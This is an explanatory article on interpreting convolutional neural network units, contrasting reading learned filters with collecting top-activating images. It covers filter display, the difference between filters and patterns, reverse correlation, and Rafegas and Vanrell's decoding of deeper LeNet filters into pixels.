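# Reading convolutional network units from their filters or from their top-activating images

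## Units, filters and two ways to find out what a unit detects

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly on images. It takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and processes it in a series of layers. Each layer does the same small calculation at every position of the grid and passes the results to the next layer. In an image classifier, the last layer gives a probability for each possible label, such as "keyboard" or "Irish setter".

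A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the numbers in these calculations. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels on a large collection of example images. The resulting network works, but training doesn't explain how. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, has 60 million learned numbers (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*), and nobody can make sense of that many just by reading them.

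Researchers therefore often study one small component at a time, called a unit, and ask what it detects, which might be an edge at a certain angle, fur, or printed text. There are two main ways to find out. One is to read the unit's learned weights as a picture of the shape it responds to. The other is to run many images through the network and look for what the images that produce the unit's strongest responses have in common.

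### How a unit computes its activation

A greyscale image is a single grid of brightness values. A colour image is a stack of three grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, or kernels, which are small arrays of learned weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products, and then adds another learned number, the bias. Repeating this at every position gives a new grid of numbers, which is one output channel of the layer.

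A unit is one such output channel, with the filter that produces it. The same weights apply at every image position, so a unit that detects vertical edges does so anywhere in the picture. The number that it outputs at one position is its activation there. (Many papers say "neuron", "channel" or "feature map" where this terminology has "unit".)

Here is a filter for vertical edges, with two patches of a greyscale image in which 0 is dark and 1 is bright:

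```
filter            patch A           patch B
-1   0   1        0   1   1         0   0   0
-1   0   1        0   1   1         1   1   1
-1   0   1        0   1   1         1   1   1
```

Patch A has a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right. Each of its rows contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the total is 3. Patch B has a horizontal edge. Its top row contributes 0, and in the other two rows the −1 and the 1 cancel, so the total is 0. With a bias of −1, the totals become 2 and −1.

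Most convolutional layers then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations are therefore 2 for patch A and 0 for patch B. A mirror image of patch A, bright on the left, would give −3 before the bias and −4 after it, and the ReLU would turn that into 0 as well. An activation of 0 alone doesn't show whether a patch is unrelated to the filter or opposite to it.

The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* has an even smaller example, a filter with two weights, 1 and −1, that slides across a white image with a black band down the middle. The output is 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns back to white, and 0 everywhere else. The chapter also shows that training can find such a filter. In one run, gradient descent started from random weights, used only the image and the correct output, and reached about 1.04 and −0.93 after ten steps.

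Many layers also shrink their output by pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest value from each small block, so a block with the activations 2, 0, 0 and 1 becomes a single 2. The result records that there was an edge somewhere in the block, but not exactly where. In the classifier that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, each convolutional layer consists of filters followed by a ReLU and, optionally, pooling.

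Each activation depends on a limited region of the original image, its receptive field. For a unit in the first layer, this is the patch under the filter. Deeper units have larger receptive fields because each of their inputs already summarizes a patch. With two layers of 2 × 2 filters, for example, a second-layer activation depends on four first-layer activations, which together cover a 3 × 3 block of pixels. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster with depth. In the network that Girshick and colleagues (2013) used in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, a unit after the fifth convolutional layer has a receptive field of 195 × 195 pixels, which is most of the 227 × 227 input.

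### Why a filter can serve as a template

The name "convolution" is slightly wrong. In mathematics, convolution flips the filter horizontally and vertically before multiplying. Deep-learning software generally skips the flip, which makes the operation a cross-correlation. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used library, defines its standard convolutional layer, *Conv2d*, this way. Skipping the flip doesn't affect the network's performance, because if the software did flip the filters, training would produce flipped weights.

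The flip does matter when a person inspects the weights. With the flip, the filter in the example above would respond to edges that are bright on the left, the reverse of how it appears on the page. Without it, positive weights sit where bright pixels raise the result and negative weights sit where dark pixels do, so the filter resembles the pattern it detects. Rafegas and Vanrell (2015) build on this in *Understanding learned CNN features through Filter Decoding with Substitution*, where they treat each output value as a measure of how similar the filter is to the patch around that position.

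The resemblance has a precise form. Write the filter's weights as a list w and the patch's pixel values as a list x. Leaving the bias aside, the response is the dot product

w · x = |w| |x| cos θ,

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists (the square root of the sum of squares) and θ is the angle between them. A brighter patch gives a larger response whatever its shape, so a fair comparison needs patches of equal length. Any patch is the sum of a part proportional to w and a part at right angles to w. The second part adds nothing to the dot product but takes up some of the available length. The response is therefore largest when the second part is zero, which means that the best patch is proportional to the filter itself.

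In the example, the filter and both patches have the same length, √6. Patch A gives 3 and patch B gives 0, while a patch identical to the filter would give 6, the maximum for that length. Such a patch contains negative pixel values, which can occur because the average brightness is often subtracted from images before they are given to a network. A value of −1 then means "darker than average".

The result still holds with a bias and a ReLU, because the bias adds the same amount for every patch and the ReLU never reverses the order of two responses. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) state the general rule that, for a first-layer unit and inputs of bounded length, the input that maximizes the activation is proportional to the filter.

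Of all patches with the same length as the filter, the filter itself activates the unit most, but many other patches activate it too. Patch A with its brightness doubled gives an activation of 6, the same as the perfect match, so a high activation can come from a close match at low contrast or a rough match at high contrast.

### What changes at the second layer

The flat grid described so far is only right for a greyscale input. In general, a filter has one slice for each channel of the layer below, and the unit adds up the results from all the slices. Lecture slides by Maji (2026) give the example of a 5 × 5 × 3 filter on a 32 × 32 × 3 colour image. This filter has 75 weights, and because its three slices are for red, green and blue, one can display them as a tiny colour picture.

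The second layer takes in the output of the first, which has one channel for each first-layer unit. Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 first-layer units, so every second-layer filter has 96 slices. VGG-M, the image classifier that Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) studied in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, has 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 units in its five convolutional layers. A filter in its third layer therefore has 256 slices, and one in its fourth or fifth has 512, which is too many to show as a single colour image because a display has only three primary colours.

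Printing the slices separately, as 96 small grey pictures, doesn't solve the problem. A large weight in the 40th slice means that the second-layer unit's activation rises when the 40th first-layer unit is active at that spot, but one still needs to know what the 40th unit detects. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where one has to work out names for the variables before the instructions make sense.

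Suppose a second-layer unit has just two inputs, the vertical-edge unit described earlier and a similar unit for horizontal edges that are dark above and bright below. One slice of its filter has positive weights down the left column, and the other has positive weights along the top row. The unit responds to the upper left corner of a bright square. Neither slice looks like a corner, and a reader would have to know what both inputs detect to work out that the filter detects corners.

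In this layer, the best input is still proportional to the filter, but it is a stack of activations rather than an image. If some of the weights are negative, the stack would have to contain negative activations, which a ReLU never outputs. Even without negative weights, there may be no image that produces the stack, because neighbouring activations depend on overlapping pixels and can't vary independently. To see a deeper filter as a shape, one has to translate it back into pixels, and every way of doing so involves approximations.

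### What each method claims

Yosinski and colleagues divide methods for studying single units into "network-centric" ones, which need only the trained network, and "dataset-centric" ones, which also need images to run through it. Reading weights is network-centric, and collecting top-activating images is dataset-centric.

| | Reading the weights | Collecting top-activating images |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | The trained network | The trained network and a dataset |
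| Produces | A pattern of positive and negative weights, in pixel form if possible | The images or crops with the highest activations |
| Claims | This pattern would raise the activation | These images raised it most, out of the ones in the dataset |
| Main difficulty | Getting from a deeper filter to pixels | Deciding what the images have in common, and which part of each one matters |

Feature visualization, or activation maximization, is another network-centric method, but it doesn't read the weights directly. An algorithm starts from a random image and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase a unit's activation. Like weight reading, this method shows what would activate the unit, and the resulting image may not resemble anything in a photograph.

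A unit's top-activating images correctly record its strongest responses in a dataset, but they may not show everything that would activate it. Yosinski and colleagues found a fifth-layer unit whose top nine training images suggested a dog-face detector. When they fed live video into the network, the unit also responded to flowers on a blanket, although none of the nine images contained flowers. Top-activating images also tend to leave out whatever lowers the activation, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?*, while the negative weights in a first-layer filter are visible.

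Unlike top-activating images, a unit's weights describe its response to every possible input, including many that never occur. On their own, they don't show which of those patterns appear in photographs. Beyond the first layer, the accuracy of a weight reading also depends on how accurately the weights are translated into pixels.

By 2015, researchers usually interpreted units in deeper layers by looking at their strong responses. Girshick and colleagues had ranked about 10 million image regions by a unit's activation and displayed the top ones. They said this method "directly shows what the network learned", though strictly it shows which of those regions activated the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus had shown the nine strongest activations for each unit, with a reconstruction of the part of each image that caused the activation. In 2015, Rafegas and Vanrell proposed instead to decode each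 deeper filter into pixels from the weights alone and interpret units by the "intrinsic shapes" of their filters.

Lee and others had already pictured second-layer units as weighted sums of first-layer filters in 2008, according to Erhan and colleagues. Rafegas and Vanrell argued that their approach would suit a wider range of networks than the study of top images, but they tested it only on LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, and left natural photographs for later work. In the 2017 paper on VGG-M, they and their colleagues used photographs and pictured each unit with a weighted average of its top-activating crops.

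Top images have remained the more common choice. Voss and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers often publish pictures of first-layer weights but rarely look at the weights of any other layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes viewing the most activating images as a common method for vision models in general, but reports that whole images were uninformative for features that respond to only one or two small patches. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also call it a typical approach in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), but object that a finite dataset may contain only weak examples of what a feature responds to.

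## Reading the filters of the first layer

Unlike a deeper filter, a first-layer filter can be viewed directly as a small colour picture. The picture shows the filter's weights exactly and leaves out only the bias, which sets how strongly the input must match the filter before the activation rises above zero.

Researchers generally accept this way of interpreting first-layer units. For example, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) left the very first convolutional layers out of the study with human participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* because those units can be interpreted more directly by inspecting their filters.

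### Displaying the weights

Suppose that a network's first layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, each with 147 weights. To display them:

1. Read out the weights. In PyTorch they form an array of size 64 × 3 × 7 × 7, with the colour channels before the height and width.
2. Move the colour channels to the end, because functions that display images usually expect height, width and channels in that order.
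3. Check the order of the colours. The OpenCV library loads photographs with blue first and red last, as Birchfield (2026) warns in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, while other Python libraries put red first. If the network learned from blue-first images, reverse the channels, or red and blue will change places in the picture.
4. Rescale the weights to the range of pixel values.
5. Enlarge each filter without smoothing, so that every weight becomes a visible square, and arrange the filters in a grid.

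The rescaling needs some care, because weights can be negative and brightness can't. A good choice is

v = w / (2m) + 1/2,

where w is a weight, m is the largest absolute weight in the filter, and v is the displayed brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use this formula for images that they project back from deeper layers, and it suits filters equally well. A weight of zero always becomes mid-grey. In a greyscale filter, anything lighter is positive and anything darker is negative.

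For a filter whose weights run from −0.1 to 0.3, the formula above gives a brightness of 0.33 for −0.1, 0.5 for zero and 1 for 0.3. The more obvious method, making the smallest weight black and the largest white, moves the zero point. It would give a zero weight in this filter a brightness of 0.25, making it look negative.

One can compute m separately for each filter or once for the whole layer. Separate values make faint filters visible, but they turn a filter whose weights are all near zero into a high-contrast picture of noise. A shared m keeps such a filter grey, so both versions are worth looking at.

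### Edges, colour contrasts and blobs

The first-layer filters of different image classifiers look similar. Many show parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the border. These are Gabor filters, and they respond to edges or fine stripes at the same angle. If the stripes are black and white, the weights for red, green and blue are about equal, so the unit responds to brightness and ignores hue.

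Other filters have one colour on one side and roughly the complementary colour on the other. Suppose a filter has only two pixels. The left one has the weights 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2 for red, green and blue, which the formula displays as yellow. The right one has the opposite weights and appears blue. A yellow pixel (1, 1, 0) to the left of a blue one (0, 0, 1) produces a response of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. White to the left of black produces 0.2, and two white pixels produce 0. This unit responds most to a border between yellow and blue, but it also responds weakly to an edge between light and dark.

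Blobs are the third common type. They have a spot in the middle that differs in brightness or colour from its surroundings, and they respond to small spots of that kind.

Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs. This makes sense in a network with ReLUs, because the vertical-edge filter described earlier gives an activation of 0 for an edge that is bright on the left. The network needs a second filter, with the signs reversed, to detect that edge.

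Some filters don't fit any of these descriptions. InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a 2014 image classifier, has messier first-layer filters than many other networks, possibly because training had little effect on its earliest layers.

### A large weight where there is no signal

A dark area in one of these pictures means that darkening those pixels would raise the unit's activation. The images that activate the unit strongly may still not be dark there, even if the unit is purely linear, with no ReLU.

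Kindermans and colleagues demonstrate this with an input of just two numbers, following an example by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In terms of pixels, suppose that a small lamp shines on the first pixel only, with brightness y, while daylight of brightness e falls on both. The lamp is the signal and the daylight is a nuisance that varies independently of it. The input is then (y + e, e), and the filter (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly:

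1 × (y + e) − 1 × e = y.

| Lamp (y) | Daylight (e) | Pixels | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | (5, 5) | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | (6, 5) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

When the lamp comes on, only the first pixel changes, so the signal lies along the direction (1, 0). The second pixel contains no information about the lamp, and the filter's second weight only cancels the daylight. Displayed as an image, however, the filter is a white pixel next to a black one, which can wrongly suggest that the unit detects bright–dark pairs.

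Haufe and colleagues describe the same mistake in brain recordings. In their example, one channel picks up brain activity plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. A classifier gives both channels equally large weights. A surgeon who took large weights as a sign of brain activity could cut in the wrong place.

This is consistent with the rule that, among patches of equal length, the one proportional to the filter gives the largest response. The patch (1, −1) gives a response of 2, while a patch of the same length along (1, 0) gives only about 1.4. But (1, −1) never occurs in Kindermans and colleagues' example, because it requires y = 2 and e = −1, and y always lies between −1 and 1.

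The filter also depends more on the nuisance than on the signal. If the daylight reaches the second pixel at half strength, the input is (y + e, e/2) and the filter has to be (1, −2). The pixel without signal now has the larger weight. Suppose instead that the daylight is equal again but half of the lamp's light spills over to the second pixel. The input is then (y + e, y/2 + e) and the filter is (2, −2), which is the same as (1, −1) after rescaling. Someone who has only the weights can't tell whether the lamp lights both pixels or just the first.

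The dark stripes of a Gabor filter are ambiguous in the same way. They may mark places where the activating images are dark, cancel the overall brightness of the patch, or do both.

If the nuisance is random noise that affects each pixel independently, the filter looks like its signal. No choice of weights can cancel such noise, and Kindermans and colleagues point out that the smallest filter that still passes the signal at full strength then points in the signal's direction.

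### From the filter to the pattern

Both papers use "pattern" to mean the direction in which the input varies with the response. In the lamp example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

One can calculate the pattern from the filter and a collection of inputs. Let x be a patch after subtracting the average patch, and let r = w · x be the unit's response without the bias. Now split the patch into two parts,

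x = a r + d,

where a is the pattern and d is whatever remains, with the condition that d is uncorrelated with r. Taking the covariance of both sides with r removes d and leaves

Cov(x, r) = a Var(r).

Because r is a weighted sum of the pixels, Cov(x, r) equals Σw. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the input, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Therefore

a = Σw / Var(r).

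The pattern is proportional to the input covariance times the filter. Haufe and colleagues prove that this is the only solution.

To check it on the example, let the lamp's brightness have a variance of 1 and the daylight a variance of 4. The first pixel then has a variance of 5, the second has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4:

```
Σ = | 5  4 |     w = |  1 |     Σw = | 5 - 4 | = | 1 |
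    | 4  4 |         | -1 |          | 4 - 4 |   | 0 |
```

The variance of the response is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be.

For a real first-layer unit, one doesn't need to compute the whole matrix. One can cut many patches out of photographs, preprocess them like the network's input, and subtract the average patch from each. Multiplying each patch by the unit's response to it, averaging the products, and dividing by the variance of the responses gives a result the same size as the filter, which one can display in the same way.

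Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated recordings from an 8 × 8 grid of channels. Each recording combined a weak signal, a much stronger distractor and random noise. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners of the grid, and the distractor in the upper left and upper right. Classifiers trained to detect the signal had large weights in the upper right corner, where the signal was absent. Over 100 data sets, the filters of three types of classifier had average correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 with the true pattern. The patterns calculated from those filters had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 with it.

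The formula describes the response before the ReLU. Because a ReLU discards negative responses, Kindermans and colleagues also tried a version that calculates a separate pattern for inputs that produce positive responses. The two versions performed about equally well in all but one of the convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier.

### The effect of photographs

If all pixels varied independently and by the same amount, Σw would be proportional to w, and the filter and the pattern would look the same. But neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so multiplying by Σ spreads each weight over the pixels around it.

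Take a row of six pixels and a filter that compares the middle two. Let each pixel have a variance of 1, and let the correlation between two pixels halve with every step of distance. Up to an overall scale, the result is

```
filter     0       0      -1      1     0      0
pattern   -0.125  -0.25   -0.5    0.5   0.25   0.125
```

The filter has zero weight on the outer four pixels, but they are part of the pattern because if the fourth pixel is brighter than the third, the fifth and sixth are probably bright as well. The cosine of the angle between filter and pattern is 0.87 when neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the cosine falls to 0.64, and the pattern becomes a broad step from a dark half to a bright half.

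The blurring also shows up when the filter is broken into stripes of different frequencies. In natural stimuli, coarse variation is much stronger than fine variation. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* (Lesica, Ishii and colleagues, 2008) gives the usual rule that power falls as 1/f^α, where f is the frequency and α is typically between 1 and 3. Multiplying by the covariance scales each frequency in the filter by its power in the images. With α = 2, halving the width of the stripes cuts this scaling factor to a quarter, so fine detail fades from the pattern.

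If the remainder d in the equation x = a r + d averages to zero at every level of response, the average of the patches that strongly activate a unit points along a, not along w. This average is a smoothed version of the filter.

Neuroscientists can't read a neuron's weights, so they use reverse correlation, which Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004) explain in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*. An experimenter shows an animal a long series of random images, records when a neuron fires, and averages the images that came just before each spike. If the neuron applies a linear filter followed by a non-linear step, this spike-triggered average recovers the filter, provided that all images of the same vector length are equally likely. Gaussian white noise meets this condition, but photographs don't.

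Lesica and colleagues simulated a neuron with two inputs, the filter (0.3, −0.15) and a rectifier equivalent to a ReLU. With white noise, the response-weighted average of the inputs pointed along the filter. With correlated noise, it shifted towards the direction in which the inputs varied most. This shift can give an input the opposite sign from its filter weight. If both inputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, then Σw, the covariance matrix times the filter, is (0.18, 0.09). The second input is therefore higher than usual when the neuron responds strongly, even though its weight is negative.

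In principle, multiplying the average by the inverse of the covariance matrix undoes the blurring, but this doesn't work well for photographs. In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek simulated a neuron with a known oriented filter and a threshold, and used patches of photographs as its input. The spike-triggered average was a broadened version of the filter. After the correction, its overlap with the true filter was only about 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match, even though they had removed the effect of random firing from the average. Searching instead for the direction that carries the most information about the spikes gave an overlap of 0.92.

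The correction failed because brightness in photographs isn't normally distributed and the threshold makes the response non-linear. The same two problems limit the pattern formula, which gives the exact covariance between the pixels and a linear response. An average over only the strongest patches can look somewhat different. Lesica and colleagues found a bias even with uncorrelated inputs when the distribution of those inputs was lopsided, as the distribution of brightness in nature often is.

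Anyone with the network can read a first-layer unit's filter directly, so there is no reason to recover it from images. The useful calculation starts from the filter and finds the pattern the unit responds to.

### When to use the filter and when the pattern

The filter shows how the unit computes its response. Brightening one pixel alone changes the response before the ReLU in proportion to the weight at that pixel. In the lamp example, brightening the second pixel lowers the response even though that pixel contains no signal.

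The pattern shows what is usually in the image when the unit responds strongly, and it is easier to compare with the unit's top-activating images than the filter is. The Neuron Feature, the weighted average of top-activating crops that Rafegas and colleagues used for VGG-M, is closer to a pattern than to a filter. It can look smoother than the corresponding first-layer filter without either picture being wrong.

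How much the choice between the filter and a pattern calculated from images matters depends on the layer. Kindermans and colleagues measured this in VGG-16 by using either the filter or the pattern to estimate which part of the input had produced each unit's response. They subtracted that part and tested how well a linear formula could still predict the response from the remainder. If the estimate is good, the prediction should be poor.

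In the first layer, subtracting along the filter removed some of this information, which suggests that filters and patterns are similar there. In higher layers, subtracting along the filter removed little more than subtracting along a random direction, while the calculated patterns removed much more throughout the network. It is therefore reasonable, at least in this network, to read a first-layer filter as a rough picture of what activates the unit. Reading filters this way is much less safe in deeper layers, even before one tries to turn their weights into pixels.

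## Projecting a deeper filter back to the image

The weights of a deeper filter refer to other units, so Rafegas and Vanrell devised a way to translate those weights into pixels. The result, called a decoded filter, is a single picture that one reads like a first-layer filter.

This projection assumes that a first-layer unit's high activation means the image patch resembles the unit's filter. One can then replace a second-layer weight on that unit with the filter multiplied by the weight.

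### Replacing each weight with a filter

Take an image that is just a row of pixels, a first-layer unit with the filter [1, −1], and a second-layer unit with the filter [1, 2]. Decoding the second filter looks like this:

```
weight 1 becomes    1   -1
weight 2 becomes         2   -2
sum                 1    1   -2
```

The two copies are one pixel apart because neighbouring weights apply to neighbouring activations. They overlap at the middle pixel, where −1 and 2 add up to 1.

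A direct calculation gives the same answer. For three pixels a, b and c, the first layer outputs a − b and b − c. The second layer then outputs

(a − b) + 2(b − c) = a + b − 2c,

and the coefficients are those of the decoded filter. If the network has no ReLU or pooling between the two layers, the decoded filter gives exactly the unit's response, apart from the biases. (It is then the same thing as the expanded weights between the unit and the pixels.) A ReLU breaks the equality. For the pixels (0, 1, 0), the first layer outputs −1 and 1, and the decoded filter gives a response of 1. A ReLU would turn the −1 into 0, and the unit's response would be 2.

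With several slices, one decodes each slice using the filter of the unit it refers to and adds up the results. The corner detector described earlier is a good test. Let the slice for the vertical-edge unit have a 1 in each position of its left column, let the slice for the horizontal-edge unit have a 1 in each position of its top row, and let all other weights be 0. Each 3 × 3 slice becomes a 5 × 5 picture:

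```
vertical-edge slice    horizontal-edge slice    decoded filter
-1  0  1  0  0         -1 -2 -3 -2 -1           -2 -2 -2 -2 -1
-2  0  2  0  0          0  0  0  0  0           -2  0  2  0  0
-3  0  3  0  0          1  2  3  2  1           -2  2  6  2  1
-2  0  2  0  0          0  0  0  0  0           -2  0  2  0  0
-1  0  1  0  0          0  0  0  0  0           -1  0  1  0  0
```

The sum is negative along the top and left and mostly positive inside, so it shows the upper left corner of a bright square.

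Pooling layers need a different step. Where the network shrank its output to half the width and height, the algorithm enlarges the picture to twice the width and height. The whole procedure is:

1. Start with all the slices of the filter.
2. Go down one layer. If it is a pooling layer, enlarge every slice.
3. If it is a convolutional layer, replace every weight with the filter of the unit it refers to, multiplied by the weight. Add the copies where they overlap.
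4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture consists of pixels.
5. Add up everything that remains into one picture.

Rafegas and Vanrell's pseudocode adds up the slices only at the end. Every step is linear, so adding them at every layer gives the same picture with much less computation.

### What enlarging does to max pooling

Enlarging the filter is a rough substitute for undoing max pooling. Suppose the network in the one-dimensional example passes only the larger of each pair of first-layer outputs to the second layer. If enlarging repeats each value, the filter [1, 2] becomes [1, 1, 2, 2], and replacing each of these four weights with a copy of [1, −1] scaled by that weight, then adding the copies where they overlap, gives [1, 0, 1, 0, −2].

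This is the correct filter for a network that adds up each pair of outputs. The real unit depends on only one output from each pair, so four combinations can determine its response, each with its own best pattern. One of these patterns is [1, −1, 0, 2, −2]. The decoded filter is proportional to the average of all four and is a weaker stimulus than the best of them. When the decoded filter is used as the input, the first-layer outputs are 1, −1, 1 and 2. Pooling keeps 1 and 2, and the response is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The pattern [1, −1, 0, 2, −2], scaled to the same norm, produces about 7.7.

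A filter decoded through a pooling layer tends to look like a blurred mixture of sharper patterns. The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus avoids some of this blur by recording where each maximum was, but it needs an input image to do so.

### Why not invert the convolution?

A true inverse would recover a layer's input from its output. Rafegas and Vanrell considered two ways to calculate one and rejected both. A convolution is a multiplication in the frequency domain, so one could undo it by dividing, but this fails at any frequency the filter removes completely. Methods that minimize the error instead, like the Wiener filter, recover the original image only for certain filters, such as narrow blurs. One can also write the convolution as a system of linear equations, but that system doesn't always have a solution.

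Different inputs to a filter can produce the same output. For example, the filter [1, −1] produces (0, 0) from both rows (5, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 0), so the input cannot be recovered from the output alone.

They also objected to deconvolutional networks, which send activations back towards the pixels through transposed filters. They argued that this wrongly treats correlation and convolution as inverses, and that substitution is a better approximation. They were right that the operations aren't inverses. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) advises against the name "deconvolution" for this reason, since a transposed convolution recovers only the size of the input. But substitution is itself a transposed convolution, so it isn't an inverse either. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes transposed convolution as multiplying the filter by each element of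 the input, placing the results at the corresponding positions, and adding them up.

The filtering step is therefore the same in both methods. Zeiler and Fergus flip each filter before they convolve with it, and in software that doesn't flip filters itself, this amounts to pasting unflipped copies. The rest of the procedure differs. Zeiler and Fergus start from the activation that a particular image produced, use the recorded positions of the maxima, and apply a ReLU on the way down, whereas Rafegas and Vanrell start from a filter and need no image.

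A better reason to prefer substitution would hold even if every filter had an inverse. When the layers are linear, substitution finds the pattern of a given length that activates the unit most, which is also what a first-layer filter shows. In the example without pooling, the decoded filter [1, 1, −2] gives a response of 6, the maximum for its length. An inverse would look for pixels that make the first layer output exactly (1, 2). The pixels (3, 2, 0) do this, and adding the same amount to each pixel doesn't change the output. The version with an average of zero, scaled to the length of the decoded filter, gives a response of about 5.7.

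### The decoded filters of LeNet

Rafegas and Vanrell tested the method on a version of LeNet that they trained on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. They count every operation as a layer:

| Layer | Operation | Size of each decoded filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 filters of 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 |
| 2 | Max pooling, 2 × 2 | |
| 3 | 50 filters of 5 × 5 | 14 × 14 |
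| 4 | Max pooling, 2 × 2 | |
| 5 | 500 filters of 4 × 4 | 28 × 28 |
| 6 | ReLU | |
| 7 | 10 filters of 1 × 1, one for each digit | 28 × 28 |
| 8 | Softmax, which turns the ten outputs into probabilities | |

The sizes follow from the steps of the algorithm. Enlarging doubles the width, and substitution adds the width of the lower filter minus one. A layer-3 filter starts at 5 pixels wide, grows to 10 when the algorithm passes the pooling layer, and reaches 14 when 5 × 5 filters replace its weights. A layer-5 filter goes from 4 to 8, 12, 24 and finally 28, the full width of the image. (In their text, Rafegas and Vanrell say that substitution adds the whole width of the filter, which would give 15 for layer 3, but the decoded filters they show have the correct size.)

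The filters of layer 1 need no decoding, and most were edge detectors at various angles. The decoded filters of layer 3 looked like bars, corners, line endings and crossings. Those of layer 5 covered the whole image and resembled digits. Rafegas and Vanrell showed only a few of the 500 filters in layer 5, picking ones that responded strongly to the same digit. The ones for the digit 5 looked like different ways of writing it. Each of the ten decoded filters in layer 7 contained recognizable features of its digit.

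They also used the ten layer-7 filters as a single-convolution classifier. For each filter, the image in the dataset with the highest response showed the correct digit. This is a lenient test because it involves only the best image for each filter, not the thousands of less typical ones. They did not report how accurate such a classifier would be.

A comparison in layer 5 is more informative. Rafegas and Vanrell found the image that most activated each unit in LeNet and the image that gave the highest response to the unit's decoded filter. For each unit, both images were 5s written in a similar style. The weights and the top-activating images therefore led to the same interpretation, although Rafegas and Vanrell compared only a handful of units, which they chose themselves.

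### How closely the decoded filters match the network

To measure the method's accuracy, Rafegas and Vanrell applied each decoded filter directly to the images and compared the results with the unit's responses in LeNet. With bicubic enlargement, which interpolates smoothly between values, the mean square error was 0.002 in layer 3, 0.012 in layer 5 and 0.078 in layer 7. Simpler enlargement methods gave similar errors. They concluded that all the errors were small.

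It is hard to say whether the decoded filters' responses matched the real ones in scale, because Rafegas and Vanrell normalized the contrast range of the responses for each image before comparing them. If a decoded filter gave responses four times as large as the real ones, for instance because enlarging replaced a maximum with a sum of four values, normalizing would remove the difference.

They also had no baseline. If the ten outputs of layer 7 for an image ran from 0 to 1 in even steps after normalization, guessing 0.5 for every output would give a mean square error of about 0.10, not much worse than 0.078. Actual outputs may be distributed differently, so this doesn't prove that the decoded filters of layer 7 are bad. Comparing them with decoded filters from an untrained network, or with filters assigned to the wrong units, would have made the errors easier to interpret.

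LeNet is also an unusually favourable case because it has only one ReLU, between layers 5 and 7. Up to layer 5, max pooling is the only non-linear operation, and without it the decoded filters would be exact apart from the biases. The error rises more than sixfold from layer 5 to layer 7. The ReLU is a plausible cause because it is the only new non-linear step between those layers, but the error had already risen sixfold from layer 3 to layer 5 without a ReLU. Mistakes about the 500 layer-5 units also carry over into layer 7, and the experiment can't separate their effect from the ReLU's.

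A typical classifier for photographs has many more ReLUs, and the decoding algorithm skips them. Rafegas and Vanrell left the effect of ReLUs to future work.

### A network built by hand

In their supplement, Rafegas and Vanrell describe a second network, which they designed rather than trained. It recognizes eight simple characters, including C and D. The first layer has 4 filters and the second has 14. A pooling layer follows, and then the last layer has 8 filters, one for each character.

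The decoded filters make the hierarchy easy to follow. The filter for C depends mainly on four second-layer units, each detecting a part of the letter. One detects the lower left corner and gets its input from two first-layer units. The filter for D uses the same unit because C and D share that corner.

They then gave each of the eight decoded filters to the network as an input image. In every case, the matching unit in the last layer had the highest activation, and the most active units in the lower layers were those whose decoded filters showed the corresponding parts.

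This confirms that the algorithm works as intended when a network assembles characters from parts, but not that trained networks work this way. Rafegas and Vanrell chose the weights so that the decoded filters would be clear shapes, and each character always looks the same. A trained network has to handle variation, and its units may combine many weak inputs that don't correspond to recognizable parts.

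### Do photographs have shapes to decode?

Handwritten digits also suit this method because they are defined by their strokes. The digits in MNIST are centred, similar in size and without texture or background, so a unit that helps to recognize them has little to respond to except the shape and position of the strokes. In a photograph of a cat, a network could also use the fur, colours or background to recognize the cat.

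Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether shape or texture matters more for recognizing objects. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 31.2% for InceptionV1.

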